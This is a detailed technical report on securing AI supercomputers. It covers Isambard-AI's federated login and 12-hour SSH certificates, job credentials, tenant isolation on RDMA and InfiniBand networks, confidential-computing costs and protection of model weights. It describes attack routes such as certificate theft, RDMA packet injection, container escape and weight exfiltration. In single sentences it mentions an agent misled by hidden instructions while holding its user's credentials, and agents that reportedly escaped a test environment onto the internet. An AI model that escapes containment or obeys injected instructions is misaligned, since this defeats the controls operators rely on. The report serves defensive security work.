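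In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods ask for protection against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage". Their requirements include a second authentication factor, role-based access, time-limited tokens and regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in.

On the earlier Isambard machines, users registered an SSH public key with their accounts, according to GW4 Isambard's *Request Account*. The matching private key was a standing credential, the kind intruders used against supercomputers in 2020. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, a November 2024 talk by Alam, Woods and colleagues, says of the new machine, "We don't want to hold credentials for users." Their design separates identity from access, so a researcher's university confirms who she is, and BriCS keeps the lists of who may use which project.

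### From a university login to a login node

A researcher can join only if the leader of an approved project invites her. She opens the BriCS portal and picks her university from a list. MyAccessID, a login service from the European research network GÉANT, then sends her to the university's usual login page, so BriCS never receives her password. BriCS's *Setup* describes two main exceptions. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute use their employer's login system, and people whose university can't take part get an account "of last resort" on a service run by Amazon.

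*Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024) states that every route into the system requires a second factor. For most researchers, the university seems to provide this factor, so its strength probably varies between universities.

The portal is enough for web tools such as Jupyter notebooks. To get a command line, the researcher also needs an SSH certificate, which she obtains with a small program called Clifton. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* and the two talks describe the steps:

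1. She runs Clifton on her own computer. It opens the portal in her browser, where she logs in and approves the request.
2. A certificate authority called Conch checks with Waldur, the software that holds the central record of users, projects and roles.
3. Conch signs her public key. The resulting certificate covers her projects and is valid for 12 hours.
4. She connects through a bastion, a minimal and closely patched relay machine, to a login node that the system picks at random.
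5. She arrives in an account that belongs to her and to one project, and submits her job to Slurm from there.

She has a separate account for each project, so her jobs on one project run under a different user from her jobs on another. Ordinary file permissions can then keep a job on one project from reaching the other project's data.

Unlike Google's BeyondCorp, Isambard-AI's published instructions don't require her to register her laptop or prove that it is up to date. Her location may matter, since BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that people abroad may be unable to connect for compliance and technical reasons.

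### How long each credential lasts

A server that uses SSH certificates accepts a key only with an unexpired certificate signed by an authority it trusts. An old private key that a researcher left at another centre is therefore useless by itself. A thief who copies both the key and a fresh certificate has at most 12 hours to log in, and then needs a new certificate, which requires getting past the university's login.

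BriCS publishes these limits:

| Credential or session | Limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| SSH certificate | 12 hours | The user must run Clifton again before her next connection |
| Command line on a login node | 24 hours without input | The session closes |
| Ordinary job | 24 hours | The job has to stop |
| Job on the nodes reserved for interactive work | 8 hours | The job has to stop |
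| Data of an expired project | 30 days | BriCS may delete it |

There are no public figures for two other important limits: how long the portal remembers a login, and how long an administrator's access lasts.

A twelve-hour certificate lifetime is short for research computing. MLeRP's *SSH Credentials* describes 24-hour certificates on an Australian research platform, and OpenHeartDevelopers' *Log in to an Imperial computer via SSH (OPKSSH)*, a laboratory's guide to Imperial College London's system, gives the same lifetime. But it is much longer than the hour KIT allows between one-time codes, and an attacker as fast as the Hugging Face agents could take more than 3,800 actions in twelve hours.

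SSH also checks the certificate only when a session opens, so an open session can outlast it. BriCS bans programs that keep a session alive on the login node after the user disconnects, because they would get around the 12-hour limit, and staff may end such sessions without warning. The ban is a rule rather than a technical barrier. An intruder who took over an open session could perhaps keep it for days by typing occasionally, if nobody noticed. The design is much stricter than a standing key, but it falls short of continuous authentication in NIST's sense, because the published steps include no further check of the user during a session.

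The daily certificate renewal may be weaker than it looks. BriCS's *Archived issues* advises users who have trouble getting a certificate to sign out of their account page and try again, so the system evidently remembers earlier logins. If a remembered login is enough to get a new certificate, renewal could take a single click and no second factor, and malware in the researcher's browser could presumably make that click. In April 2024 the rules for refreshing tokens were still under discussion with the funders.

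Clifton also lets the researcher approve a request on her phone by scanning a QR code, so the approval can happen on a different device from the one that receives the certificate. An attacker could in principle start Clifton on his own machine and persuade her to approve his request, much as in the device code phishing of 2025.

BriCS tells users who want to copy files between projects over SSH to install and run Clifton inside their account on the supercomputer. This reintroduces an older weakness by putting a private key and a valid certificate on the cluster, where an intruder with root could read both. The pair works for only half a day, whereas such a key might have worked for years in 2020.

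### Separate routes for users and administrators

Alam and colleagues follow NIST in dividing a supercomputer into zones. The access zone contains the portal, the certificate authority and the relay for web tools. The login nodes are in the high-performance computing zone, and the administrators' node is in the management zone. A separate set of security services collects the logs.

Conch's signing key is in a different zone from the login nodes, so an intruder with root on a login node doesn't automatically get it. By contrast, root on any node is enough to steal a MUNGE key.

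Administrators use a separate route from researchers. In the April 2024 design, an administrator logs in to an Amazon identity service with a second factor, which lets her join a VPN. She then connects by SSH over the VPN to a dedicated access node. Her role determines which parts of the system she can manage, and her administrator account is separate from any account she has as a researcher. A certificate stolen from a researcher should not give an intruder any of this access. The weak point is the dependence on outside companies, because an intruder who could issue identities at the cloud provider might be able to enter as an administrator.

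Williams and Alam said their main aims were a smaller "blast radius" (the damage one incident can do) and a reliable audit trail. They planned to send logs from every system to an off-site security centre. The centre would feed the university's monitoring and a switch to cut off the network. Off-site logs would have helped at Bath in 2020, where investigators suspected that the intruders had a tool for altering local logs.

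Alam and colleagues describe connections between services as zero trust, but their diagrams show checks only on the way into the computing zone, not between its compute nodes. The designers also required a fast network with RDMA, whose memory reads and writes carry no user credential. The compute nodes therefore appear to form one trusted domain, presumably for speed. There is no public measurement of the slowdown stricter checks would have caused.

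### Jobs that outlast their owner's login

A login shows that the researcher was present when she logged in, but a batch job may start long afterwards. A user can have up to 512 jobs waiting or running, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*. On a busy day, her certificate may expire before a job starts. Work that needs more than 24 hours has to run as a chain of jobs, each saving a checkpoint from which the next resumes.

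Suppose a researcher gets her certificate at 9 a.m. and immediately submits 14 one-day jobs, to run one after another, that train a model for two weeks. The certificate expires at 9 p.m., and even if no job has to wait in the queue, the last one finishes 324 hours after that. The jobs therefore can't depend on the certificate, or the whole chain would fail on the first evening. This also means that someone who steals a certificate and has it for 12 hours can submit two weeks of work.

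One option is to trust the scheduler to start each job under its owner's account without asking the user for a new credential. BriCS doesn't describe a separate credential for jobs, so Isambard-AI presumably works this way, as most Slurm clusters do. The job then contains no login token for an intruder to steal, though an intruder inside it can still read whatever the account can read. The larger danger is that anyone who controls the scheduler, or can forge its messages, can run programs as any user on the machine.

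A renewable job token keeps the user's authority up to date. When the researcher submits the job, a service issues a token that lasts perhaps an hour and a secret for renewing it. If her project leader removes her, the service refuses the next renewal, and the job loses access to its data within the hour. A thief who copies only the token has less than an hour to use it. The renewal secret is far more valuable to a thief because it must work for as long as the job may wait and run, which is two weeks in the example. If each job holds its own secret, an intruder in one job can steal only that secret. Storing the secrets in the scheduler is meant to prevent this, but it lets an intruder there steal everyone's. The token also carries all of the user's rights, including those the job doesn't need, unless the operator narrows it.

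The operator can also give each job its own identity, as Google does with Borg. The issuing service confirms that Slurm has started the job for a given project, then gives it a certificate that lets it, for example, read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder. The certificate expires when the job ends. Someone who steals it can reach only that job's data, though for a large training run that includes the model. Someone who steals the issuer's signing key can forge certificates for jobs that don't exist. This option takes the most work, because the storage must check job identities instead of user IDs, and the operator must still record who submitted each job.

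For a shared research machine, the most worthwhile option is probably a trusted scheduler that checks again each time a job starts. Because jobs are capped at 24 hours, a removed user's chain of jobs would stop within about a day if Slurm checked Waldur before each one to confirm that the owner still belonged to an active project. This would require no change to the storage. BriCS blocks new submissions from expired projects, but it doesn't say what happens to jobs already in the queue. It attributes the cap to fair scheduling and the need to install security patches without killing long jobs. A company training a frontier model has more reason to adopt job identities, because they limit which weights a compromised job can read.

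These measures don't cover credentials that users bring from elsewhere. For example, BriCS suggests that researchers who hit Hugging Face's download limits log in to Hugging Face from the cluster. This normally leaves an access token in the user's files. An intruder in one of the user's jobs could read the token, and the 12-hour limit doesn't apply to it.

AI agents widen the gap between identity and behaviour. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* tells users to keep a coding agent on their own computer, review the commands it suggests and run them by hand. Its login rules also forbid agents from getting around the time limit on certificates. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid identity does not show that an automated agent is doing its assigned task, because an agent misled by instructions hidden in its data still holds its user's credentials.

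### Costs and user friction

In 2024 the designers put the cost of the hardware and data centre at over £200 million, and the cost of the whole service at over £300 million across five to six years. Electricity makes up most of the running cost, and the support team is the next largest expense. There seems to be no separate public figure for the access system or the staff who built and maintain it.

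The integration took substantial work. BriCS wrote Clifton, Conch and a third program, OpenPortal, which passes instructions from the portal to the supercomputer. It also worked with OpenNode, the Estonian company behind Waldur, and the British firm StackHPC. The November 2024 talk has nine authors from the three organisations, which gives only a rough idea of the staff effort involved.

BriCS released the three programs as open source, so other operators can build on them. StackHPC has already used Conch and Clifton to build a login system for other federated projects. The company points out that with a web login alone, somebody would still have to install, replace and revoke users' SSH keys.

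*AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) reports that about 2,000 users and 900 projects came through AIRRPortal, the national application site, between its launch in July 2025 and late February 2026. Not all of them used Isambard-AI, because the site also serves Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. The figures also exclude people who joined through BriCS's own portal.

Once a project is approved, the system creates accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. New users can wait longer, since an award can take up to five days to become active and an account of last resort can take three working days. A few invitations need human review, which BriCS expects to finish within 72 hours.

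Many of the documented problems come from linking different organisations' records. A university may register a researcher with MyAccessID under a formal email address, while her project leader invites her under the one she uses. The portal then denies her access, and BriCS can't correct the invitation, because its compliance rules allow only the project leader to invite people. Clifton sometimes failed to get a certificate even for properly registered users, a fault that BriCS marked as resolved in February 2026. MobaXterm, an SSH program for Windows, fails without an error message when the certificate has expired.

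Renewing the certificate probably takes users less time than these problems do. If all 2,000 users renewed once a day and each renewal took a minute (an invented figure), the total would be about 33 hours of researchers' time a day, which is noticeable across a national service but trivial for each person. BriCS doesn't publish how many support requests are about logins or how many people gave up, so the real burden is unknown.

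### MIT's federated login and the missing tests

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had opened one of its supercomputers to outside logins several years earlier. In *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2019) report that the service had over 1,000 users and that 93% of active users were enrolled. They say the change removed most of the work of managing accounts and received "only positive feedback". They don't explain how they collected the feedback, and the 93% figure doesn't measure how often people used the new login.

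Both systems had trouble getting universities to release the details that identify a particular user. In 2019, only about a third of the universities and other organisations in the American federation released them automatically. MIT's staff had to ask each of the others, which took up to a few days. BriCS still has to create accounts of last resort for researchers whose universities don't support the same standard for releasing those details.

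Isambard-AI differs from MIT's system mainly in how it handles SSH. At MIT, users logged in to the web portal through their university and added an SSH public key, which then worked without further logins. The portal made keys easier to register and rejected weak ones, but a stolen key would still have bypassed the university's second factor, which MIT had also left optional. To close the gap these keys left, Isambard-AI makes SSH credentials expire and requires a web login for each renewal.

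Neither team reports how many accounts attackers compromised before and after the change, so there is no direct evidence that federated login reduced intrusions. In April 2024, Williams and Alam listed penetration tests and incident exercises as work in progress, and no results seem to have appeared since. A useful test would give testers a researcher's key and a fresh certificate, and record how far they got in 12 hours. It would also check whether the jobs they submitted kept running after BriCS removed the researcher from the project.

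## Separating users and tenants on a shared GPU network

The compute nodes of Isambard-AI appear to trust one another, as nodes in many training clusters do. When users or tenants share such a cluster, the operator has to separate them without slowing the traffic between accelerators. No single mechanism does this, and several of the available mechanisms fail once an intruder gains root on a node.

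### Why ordinary firewalls fit badly

Most of the traffic comes from exchanging gradients, often by a method called ring all-reduce. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The participants form a ring, and each splits its gradients into as many pieces as there are participants. They pass the pieces around the ring, adding their own contributions, and then pass the sums around until each has the complete result. With *n* participants and *G* bytes of gradients, each participant sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *G* bytes, which is almost 2*G* in a large ring.

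Suppose 1,000 nodes exchange 20 gigabytes of gradients every 10 seconds (invented figures). Each node sends about 40 gigabytes per exchange, or 4 gigabytes a second, so a central firewall would have to inspect 32 terabits a second. The traffic also comes in bursts, because the nodes finish their calculations at about the same time. If the firewall delays one node, the others have to wait for it.

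A software firewall on each node would spread the load, but it runs in the operating system, which only helps to set up an RDMA connection. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for programmable network cards, points out that later reads and writes bypass the operating system's protections, including the firewall. Rules can therefore be applied only at the network card, at the switch or when a connection opens.

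### Partitions and virtual networks

InfiniBand networks have built-in segmentation. Every packet carries a partition key, a 16-bit number in which 15 bits identify the partition and one bit gives the membership type. A central program called the subnet manager gives each network card a list of the partitions it belongs to, and the card drops packets from any other partition. Switches can make the same check at the port where a node connects.

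Full members of a partition can communicate with every other member, while limited members can communicate only with full members. If shared storage servers are full members and tenants' nodes are limited members, tenants can all reach the storage but can't use that partition to reach each other.

Partition keys are not secret and don't encrypt anything. The protection depends on the cards and switches, and ultimately on the subnet manager, so an intruder who controls the subnet manager can join any partition. InfiniBand normally starts with every node in one default partition. If the operator leaves them there as full members, they can still reach one another whatever other partitions exist. Checks at the switch are safer than checks at the card alone, because an intruder who replaces the card's firmware still can't change the switch.

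Ethernet clusters usually separate tenants with virtual networks. In a common scheme called VXLAN, a switch or DPU wraps each packet in another packet that carries the number of the tenant's virtual network, and delivers it only within that network. The current version of RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) travels in ordinary internet packets, so it can be wrapped in the same way. If the node's own operating system adds the number, an intruder with root can choose another tenant's number, so on shared clusters a switch or DPU should add it. An intruder who steals a switch administrator's credential can defeat the separation in either case.

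Neither mechanism covers NVLink, which in newer systems connects accelerators in different servers of the same rack. The operator has to partition NVLink separately or give the whole rack to one tenant.

### RDMA memory keys and their weaknesses

RDMA has its own access control for memory. A program registers a region of memory with its network card, which issues a key for it. Another machine must include the key and a memory address in each request to read or write that region. According to *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the receiving card checks that the connection exists, that the packet has the expected sequence number and that the key permits the access.

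The keys are weak protection against a deliberate attacker. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) warns that they are not secret and that attackers can guess them. Many storage systems that use RDMA register a few large regions of memory, so one correct guess can expose a lot of data. Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) concluded in *ReDMArk* that InfiniBand-type networks were insufficiently protected against attackers on the network and on the connected machines. According to Taranov (2021), they found 10 vulnerabilities, carried out six attacks and proposed eight mitigations.

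*NeVerMore* goes further, because its main attack needs no administrator rights. An ordinary user could insert packets into a connection that another program, or even the operating system's kernel, had opened through the same network card. Packets identify the receiving end of a connection but not the sending end, so the receiver couldn't distinguish the inserted packets from legitimate ones. Taranov and colleagues used this to read and change data on remote disks, bypassing file permissions.

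Giving each tenant whole nodes means this attack can't involve a neighbour on the same node, but the node's kernel may still be a target. If the kernel uses RDMA to reach shared disks, a tenant alone on the node might still be able to interfere with that connection and read other tenants' data. The storage system therefore has to limit what each node can reach, as well as what each user can reach.

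At least one gap has narrowed since the early research. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) noted that IPsec, the standard way to encrypt internet traffic, did not support RDMA, and proposed adding encryption to the network card. In 2022, *NeVerMore* tested RoCE connections that used IPsec. IPsec stopped forged packets from other machines but not from a local user, because the node encrypted that user's forged packets along with the genuine ones. RoCE still has no encryption of its own, so the operator has to add it.

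It is hard to tell from public sources whether card makers have since added the checks that would stop the local attack. The attack assumes that both users share the card directly, so giving each tenant a separate virtual card may help. Xing and Hsu cite research showing that RDMA systems can't produce audit trails, so after an intrusion investigators may have no record of what memory the intruder read.

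### Rules on a DPU, and neighbours on the same card

A DPU moves the firewall onto the network card, where a separate processor applies the operator's rules to traffic entering and leaving the server. This is safer than a software firewall on the server, because an intruder can't switch the rules off with root access alone. The intruder would also need a flaw in the DPU's own software, a credential for managing it, or a configuration that lets the server change the card's settings.

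The rules apply only to traffic that passes through the DPU. In many GPU servers, the DPU handles storage and management traffic, while simpler network cards beside the accelerators carry the gradients over the fast network. The operator still needs partitions or virtual networks to separate tenants on that network.

Tenants who share a card can also harm each other without breaking any rule about who may connect to whom. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave two containers separate virtual cards on an Nvidia BlueField-3 DPU. When one container flooded the card with connections and requests, the other's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits a second, although the attacker never used more than 5. The virtual cards appeared separate but shared small caches and processing units.

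Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *MTRDMA* on a ConnectX-6, a widely used Nvidia network card without a DPU's processor. After a neighbour opened 100 connections, the victim's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits a second on a 100-gigabit link. Their remedy, which limits how many connections each tenant can create, cut the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08% in their tests.

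Wang and colleagues call this containment rather than a security boundary, because the check runs inside the tenant's own program, where a determined tenant can tamper with it. If that happens, a cruder limit in the kernel caps the damage. These experiments exposed no data, but a tenant who can slow a rival's training run by more than 90% has an easy way to sabotage it.

### Whole nodes at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

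MIT Lincoln Laboratory avoids most of these problems on its compute nodes by not letting different users share a node at the same time. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) explain in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that once a user's job starts on a node, the scheduler fills any spare capacity only with that user's other jobs. This wastes less capacity than reserving a node for every job, because someone with hundreds of small jobs can run many of them on the same node. Users can open SSH sessions only on nodes where they have a job running.

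Whole-node scheduling depends on the scheduler, and it doesn't separate users on login nodes, storage or the network. The laboratory added other barriers there:

- Users can't see one another's running programs or queued jobs.
- They can share files only through project groups that the staff have approved, because a modified kernel blocks files that everyone can read.
- A firewall allows connections according to who owns the programs at each end.

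When a program tries to open a connection, this firewall on the receiving node queries the sending node to find out which user is running the program. It allows the connection if the same user owns both programs, or if the sending user belongs to a project group that the receiving program accepts. Later packets pass without another query, so the check adds no delay to an open connection. This suits research code, because administrators cannot write rules in advance for newly written programs.

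However, the firewall relies on the sending node to identify its own users, so an intruder with root there could presumably supply a false identity. The firewall also controls RDMA only indirectly, by blocking the ordinary connection that most RDMA programs use to exchange setup details. A program that uses InfiniBand's own connection manager bypasses this check, and a knowledgeable intruder would use it. Giving each job a separate InfiniBand partition would stop the intruder from reaching other users' nodes this way.

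Prout and colleagues acknowledge this gap and smaller ones, such as file names that remain visible in shared temporary folders. They give no penetration test results, but they report that hiding each user's programs from other users was already protecting the laboratory from a Slurm flaw when the flaw became public in 2020.

### Containers, virtual machines and the Nvidia toolkit flaw

A container gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine, but it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls which hardware the virtual machine can use. An attacker needs a flaw in the shared kernel or in the tools that set up the container to escape it. Escaping a virtual machine requires a flaw in the hypervisor or in a device the virtual machine controls directly, such as a GPU. Virtual machines are usually the stronger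 barrier because they share much less software.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the host's GPUs. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could use the flaw to gain root access to the host, and then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 in its database entry *CVE-2025-23266*.

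Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could switch off the feature that contained it. Wiz doesn't describe any attack that used the flaw. Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and it concludes that operators should not rely on containers alone to separate tenants. Wiz sells cloud security, but two escapes through one component in about a year are good support for its advice.

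Whole-node scheduling would have reduced the damage, because no other customer would have been on the host. But root access to a node may still expose the shared MUNGE key on a Slurm cluster, and on most servers it gives access to the local management controller. The safest common arrangement for tenants who don't trust each other is therefore to give each one a virtual machine that fills a whole node.

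### The network to the management controllers

Tenants should never be able to reach a baseboard management controller over the network. The strongest separation uses dedicated switches and cables. A virtual network on shared switches is cheaper but fails if somebody misconfigures a switch. Either way, each controller needs to communicate with only a few management servers, and the switches should block controllers from contacting one another. Otherwise an intruder who takes over one controller can attack all the others.

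Putting the controller on a separate network does not protect it from its own server. The operating system can usually send commands to the controller through a connection on the motherboard, so a tenant with root on a bare-metal server (one without a hypervisor) may be able to attack it from inside. Guo and Tomlinson warn that full access to a rented bare-metal server also makes attacks on the boot firmware feasible. Running the tenant in a virtual machine prevents the tenant from using the motherboard connection.

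Each controller also needs its own password. If they all share one, an intruder who learns it from one server can use it on every other controller he can reach.

### Two tenants and one set of nodes

Suppose an operator has 48 nodes with eight GPUs each. Tenant A rents 32 nodes and tenant B rents 16. After a week, A gives up 16 of its nodes and B takes them over. A careful operator would handle this as follows:

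1. Before either tenant arrives, the operator checks the firmware on every node and starts it from a clean system image.
2. The subnet manager puts A's 32 nodes in one partition and B's 16 in another. Both tenants are limited members of the storage partition, and each receives short-lived credentials for its own data.
3. The tenants train. An intruder on one of A's nodes can try to attack the other 31 but has no direct route to B's 16.
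4. When A releases 16 nodes, the operator ends the jobs on them and revokes their storage credentials. It also moves the nodes to a quarantine partition, from which they can contact only the server that reinstalls them.
5. The operator clears the GPUs' memory, cuts the power to clear the main memory, and erases the local disks. It resets the DPU and the management controller and gives them new passwords.
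6. A separate server verifies the firmware again. The operator also tries to connect from the wiped nodes to both tenants' machines and to A's data, and expects every attempt to fail.
7. The subnet manager moves the 16 nodes into B's partition, and the operator issues new credentials.

The operator quarantines the nodes before wiping them so that a program left behind by A can't contact anything in the meantime. It should also replace each node's list of partitions instead of adding to it. If one released node stayed in A's partition after joining B's, an intruder in B's job could use that node to reach the 16 nodes that A still rents.

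GPU memory needs a separate clearing step because, as Prout and colleagues explain, a GPU cannot detect a change of user and does not clear its memory by itself. The laboratory runs the manufacturer's clearing procedure in a script at the end of each job.

Verifying a wipe is harder than performing it, because a compromised operating system can report an erasure that never happened. The evidence has to come from something the tenant could not change, such as a hardware root of trust. Even that may not cover every component, because some run their own firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list network cards, GPUs and storage controllers among these.

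If steps 4 to 7 take 45 minutes (an invented figure), the operator loses 96 GPU-hours on the 16 nodes, which is less than half a percent of the GPU-hours in the week that A used them. If each tenant used the nodes for only an hour, cleaning would take up 43% of each node's time. An operator can reasonably run the full procedure only when the tenant changes, and clear just the GPUs and temporary files between one tenant's jobs.

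### What encryption and confidential computing cost

Partitions and wiping don't protect a tenant if an intruder already controls the host. Confidential computing might, because it keeps the tenant's data encrypted wherever the host could otherwise read it. The drawback is that data must also be encrypted when it travels between GPUs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements of confidential computing's performance overhead. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off. The comparison is well controlled, but both work for Confidential.ai and so have an interest in reporting a low overhead. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied training on four GPUs and found a much higher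 overhead.

| Source | Hardware and workload | Baseline | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training with 16-bit numbers | Same server, protection off | 10–13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned inference | Same server, protection off | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned inference | Same server, protection off | About 1.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, training, average of several models | Same training, unprotected | 8.68 times as long |
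| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, training GPT-2-XL, default settings | Same training, unprotected | 41.6 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, training GPT-2-XL, after tuning | Same training, unprotected | 3.03 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid found that badly configured software could slow inference (running a finished model) by 30–40%. They say Nvidia reports a low single-digit percentage slowdown for a well-configured system. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a measurable slowdown on the older H100, but calls for more detailed measurements to identify the cause.

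Both teams attribute the slowdown in training to communication, and the number of messages matters as well as their size. A ring all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, or six with four GPUs, and at each step the sender must encrypt a message and the receiver must decrypt and verify it. A model with 6 gigabytes of gradients, sent in batches of 25 megabytes, needs 240 all-reduces, so each GPU sends 1,440 protected messages per training step. Batches of 250 megabytes would cut that to 144 for the same amount of data. Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL by enlarging the batches.

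The two sets of results come from different systems and models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the technology improved in a year. An operator with B200s should probably start from the 10–13% figure, which would extend a 30-day training run to about 33 or 34 days, and then test its own workload.

Confidential mode also has smaller drawbacks. It reserves about 700 megabytes of each GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory. It limits copying between a GPU and the main memory to roughly 10 gigabytes a second, so saving a full GPU's contents takes about 18 seconds. It also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly, which could be a nuisance during a large training run.

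Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which matters most for a large cluster. They expect this traffic to be harder to protect, and the overhead could rise as the ring grows. There also seem to be no recent independent figures for encrypting InfiniBand or RoCE traffic, or for applying firewall rules on a DPU. Prout and colleagues say that IPsec has "significant overhead" and loses much of the benefit of fast network cards, but give no number. Limits on connections add almost no overhead. Wang and colleagues measured about 36 microseconds for each new connection and no loss of bandwidth.

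### One job as one trusted domain

Checks inside the fast network are weak or add a lot of overhead, so operators usually compromise by treating all the nodes of one job as a single trusted domain. The nodes exchange gradients freely, and the operator puts its checks at the edge of the domain. On the fast network, that edge is the boundary of a partition that contains only the job's nodes. The job's connections to storage, the scheduler, the login nodes and the management network each need their own enforcement point. These connections, with the possible exception of storage, carry much less traffic than the gradient exchange, so checking them is practical.

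Having no barriers between the nodes of a training job weakens the secrecy of the weights less than it seems to. In the simplest form of distributed training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, so an intruder on one node already has the weights. Larger models are split across many GPUs, and a barrier could in principle protect the parts on other nodes. But the job can usually read its own complete checkpoints, so the intruder can get the rest of the model from storage.

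Programs in the same job rarely check one another's identity, which makes an intruder harder to remove. MPI, a standard system for communication between nodes, neither encrypts data nor authenticates the other participants, according to Prout and colleagues. Responders therefore have to assume that an intruder on one node has reached every node in the job. If the job uses 400 nodes with eight GPUs each, shutting it down for 12 hours to clean them all loses 38,400 GPU-hours. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. A manager under pressure may be tempted to clean only the node that triggered the alarm.

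Each domain should cover only one job, even when a single tenant owns the whole cluster. The intruders at Hugging Face got in through a program that processed outside datasets. Such a program should not share a partition with the nodes that train a company's best model. It can run in its own domain and pass the processed data to those nodes through storage.

Large training runs also replace nodes constantly because hardware fails often. Each spare node that joins the job becomes fully trusted, so it needs the same firmware check and clean start as the original nodes before the subnet manager admits it. An operator that skips these steps to save time weakens the boundary around the job with every replacement. When a failure forces the job to restart from a checkpoint, the operator can also verify the other nodes and replace the job's credentials.

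## Protecting model weights: egress limits, two-person approval and isolated enclaves

Because an intruder in a training job can usually read its checkpoints, operators also try to stop the weights from leaving the network. The weights of some frontier models take up a terabyte or more, so a limit on outgoing traffic can slow a thief who has already got past the login and the segmentation. Such a limit is one kind of egress control, which restricts what may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. Developers combine egress control with rules that require two people to approve sensitive actions. The strictest published design keeps the weights in an enclave that engineers can't log in to.

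### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government about how to prevent the theft of weights (RAND, 2024). It proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures added at this level |
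|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access for staff, approval by several people for each copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output enforced in hardware |
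| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and experts estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A countermeasure belongs in the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks are probably not feasible for attackers at the first three levels but are feasible for states, so the measures against them appear only at SL4 and SL5.

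RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that claims to meet SL3 has measured itself against a rough guide, since RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

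### What developers say, and who has checked

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, a restriction of staff computers to approved programs, and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic aimed the protections mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, and excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. Despite the matching number, ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to withstand insiders.

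In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to the storage holding its model weights required approval by more than one person and expired after a set time. It also said that its research environment allowed outgoing traffic only to a predefined list of internet destinations. But in July 2026, its agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet. The 2024 description may not have covered that environment, but the limits on outgoing connections that OpenAI promised afterwards seem similar to those it had described in 2024.

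In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework plans only for SL2, even for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He also says that OpenAI's equivalent policy commits to no concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Nevo co-wrote the RAND report and is arguing for a government programme. Both companies may have revised their policies since he wrote.

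None of this shows how well the measures work. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, and deals with these companies regularly, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states the levels publicly. The estimate is also well over a year old.

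RAND's benchmarks call for outside checks. At SL2, an accredited outside company tests the system. At SL3, the testers are an elite team with access to the design and code, and at SL4 they repeatedly try to steal the weights. No developer seems to have published the results of such a test.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. RAND's SL3 therefore removes direct read access even from authorised staff, and RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working.

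Most staff can use a narrow service that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. Researchers who fine-tune the model can use a similar service that accepts data and corrections and returns results without revealing the weights. The security team has to review these services carefully, because functions that look harmless can leak the weights. For example, a function that returns one weight at a time lets a thief request every weight in turn.

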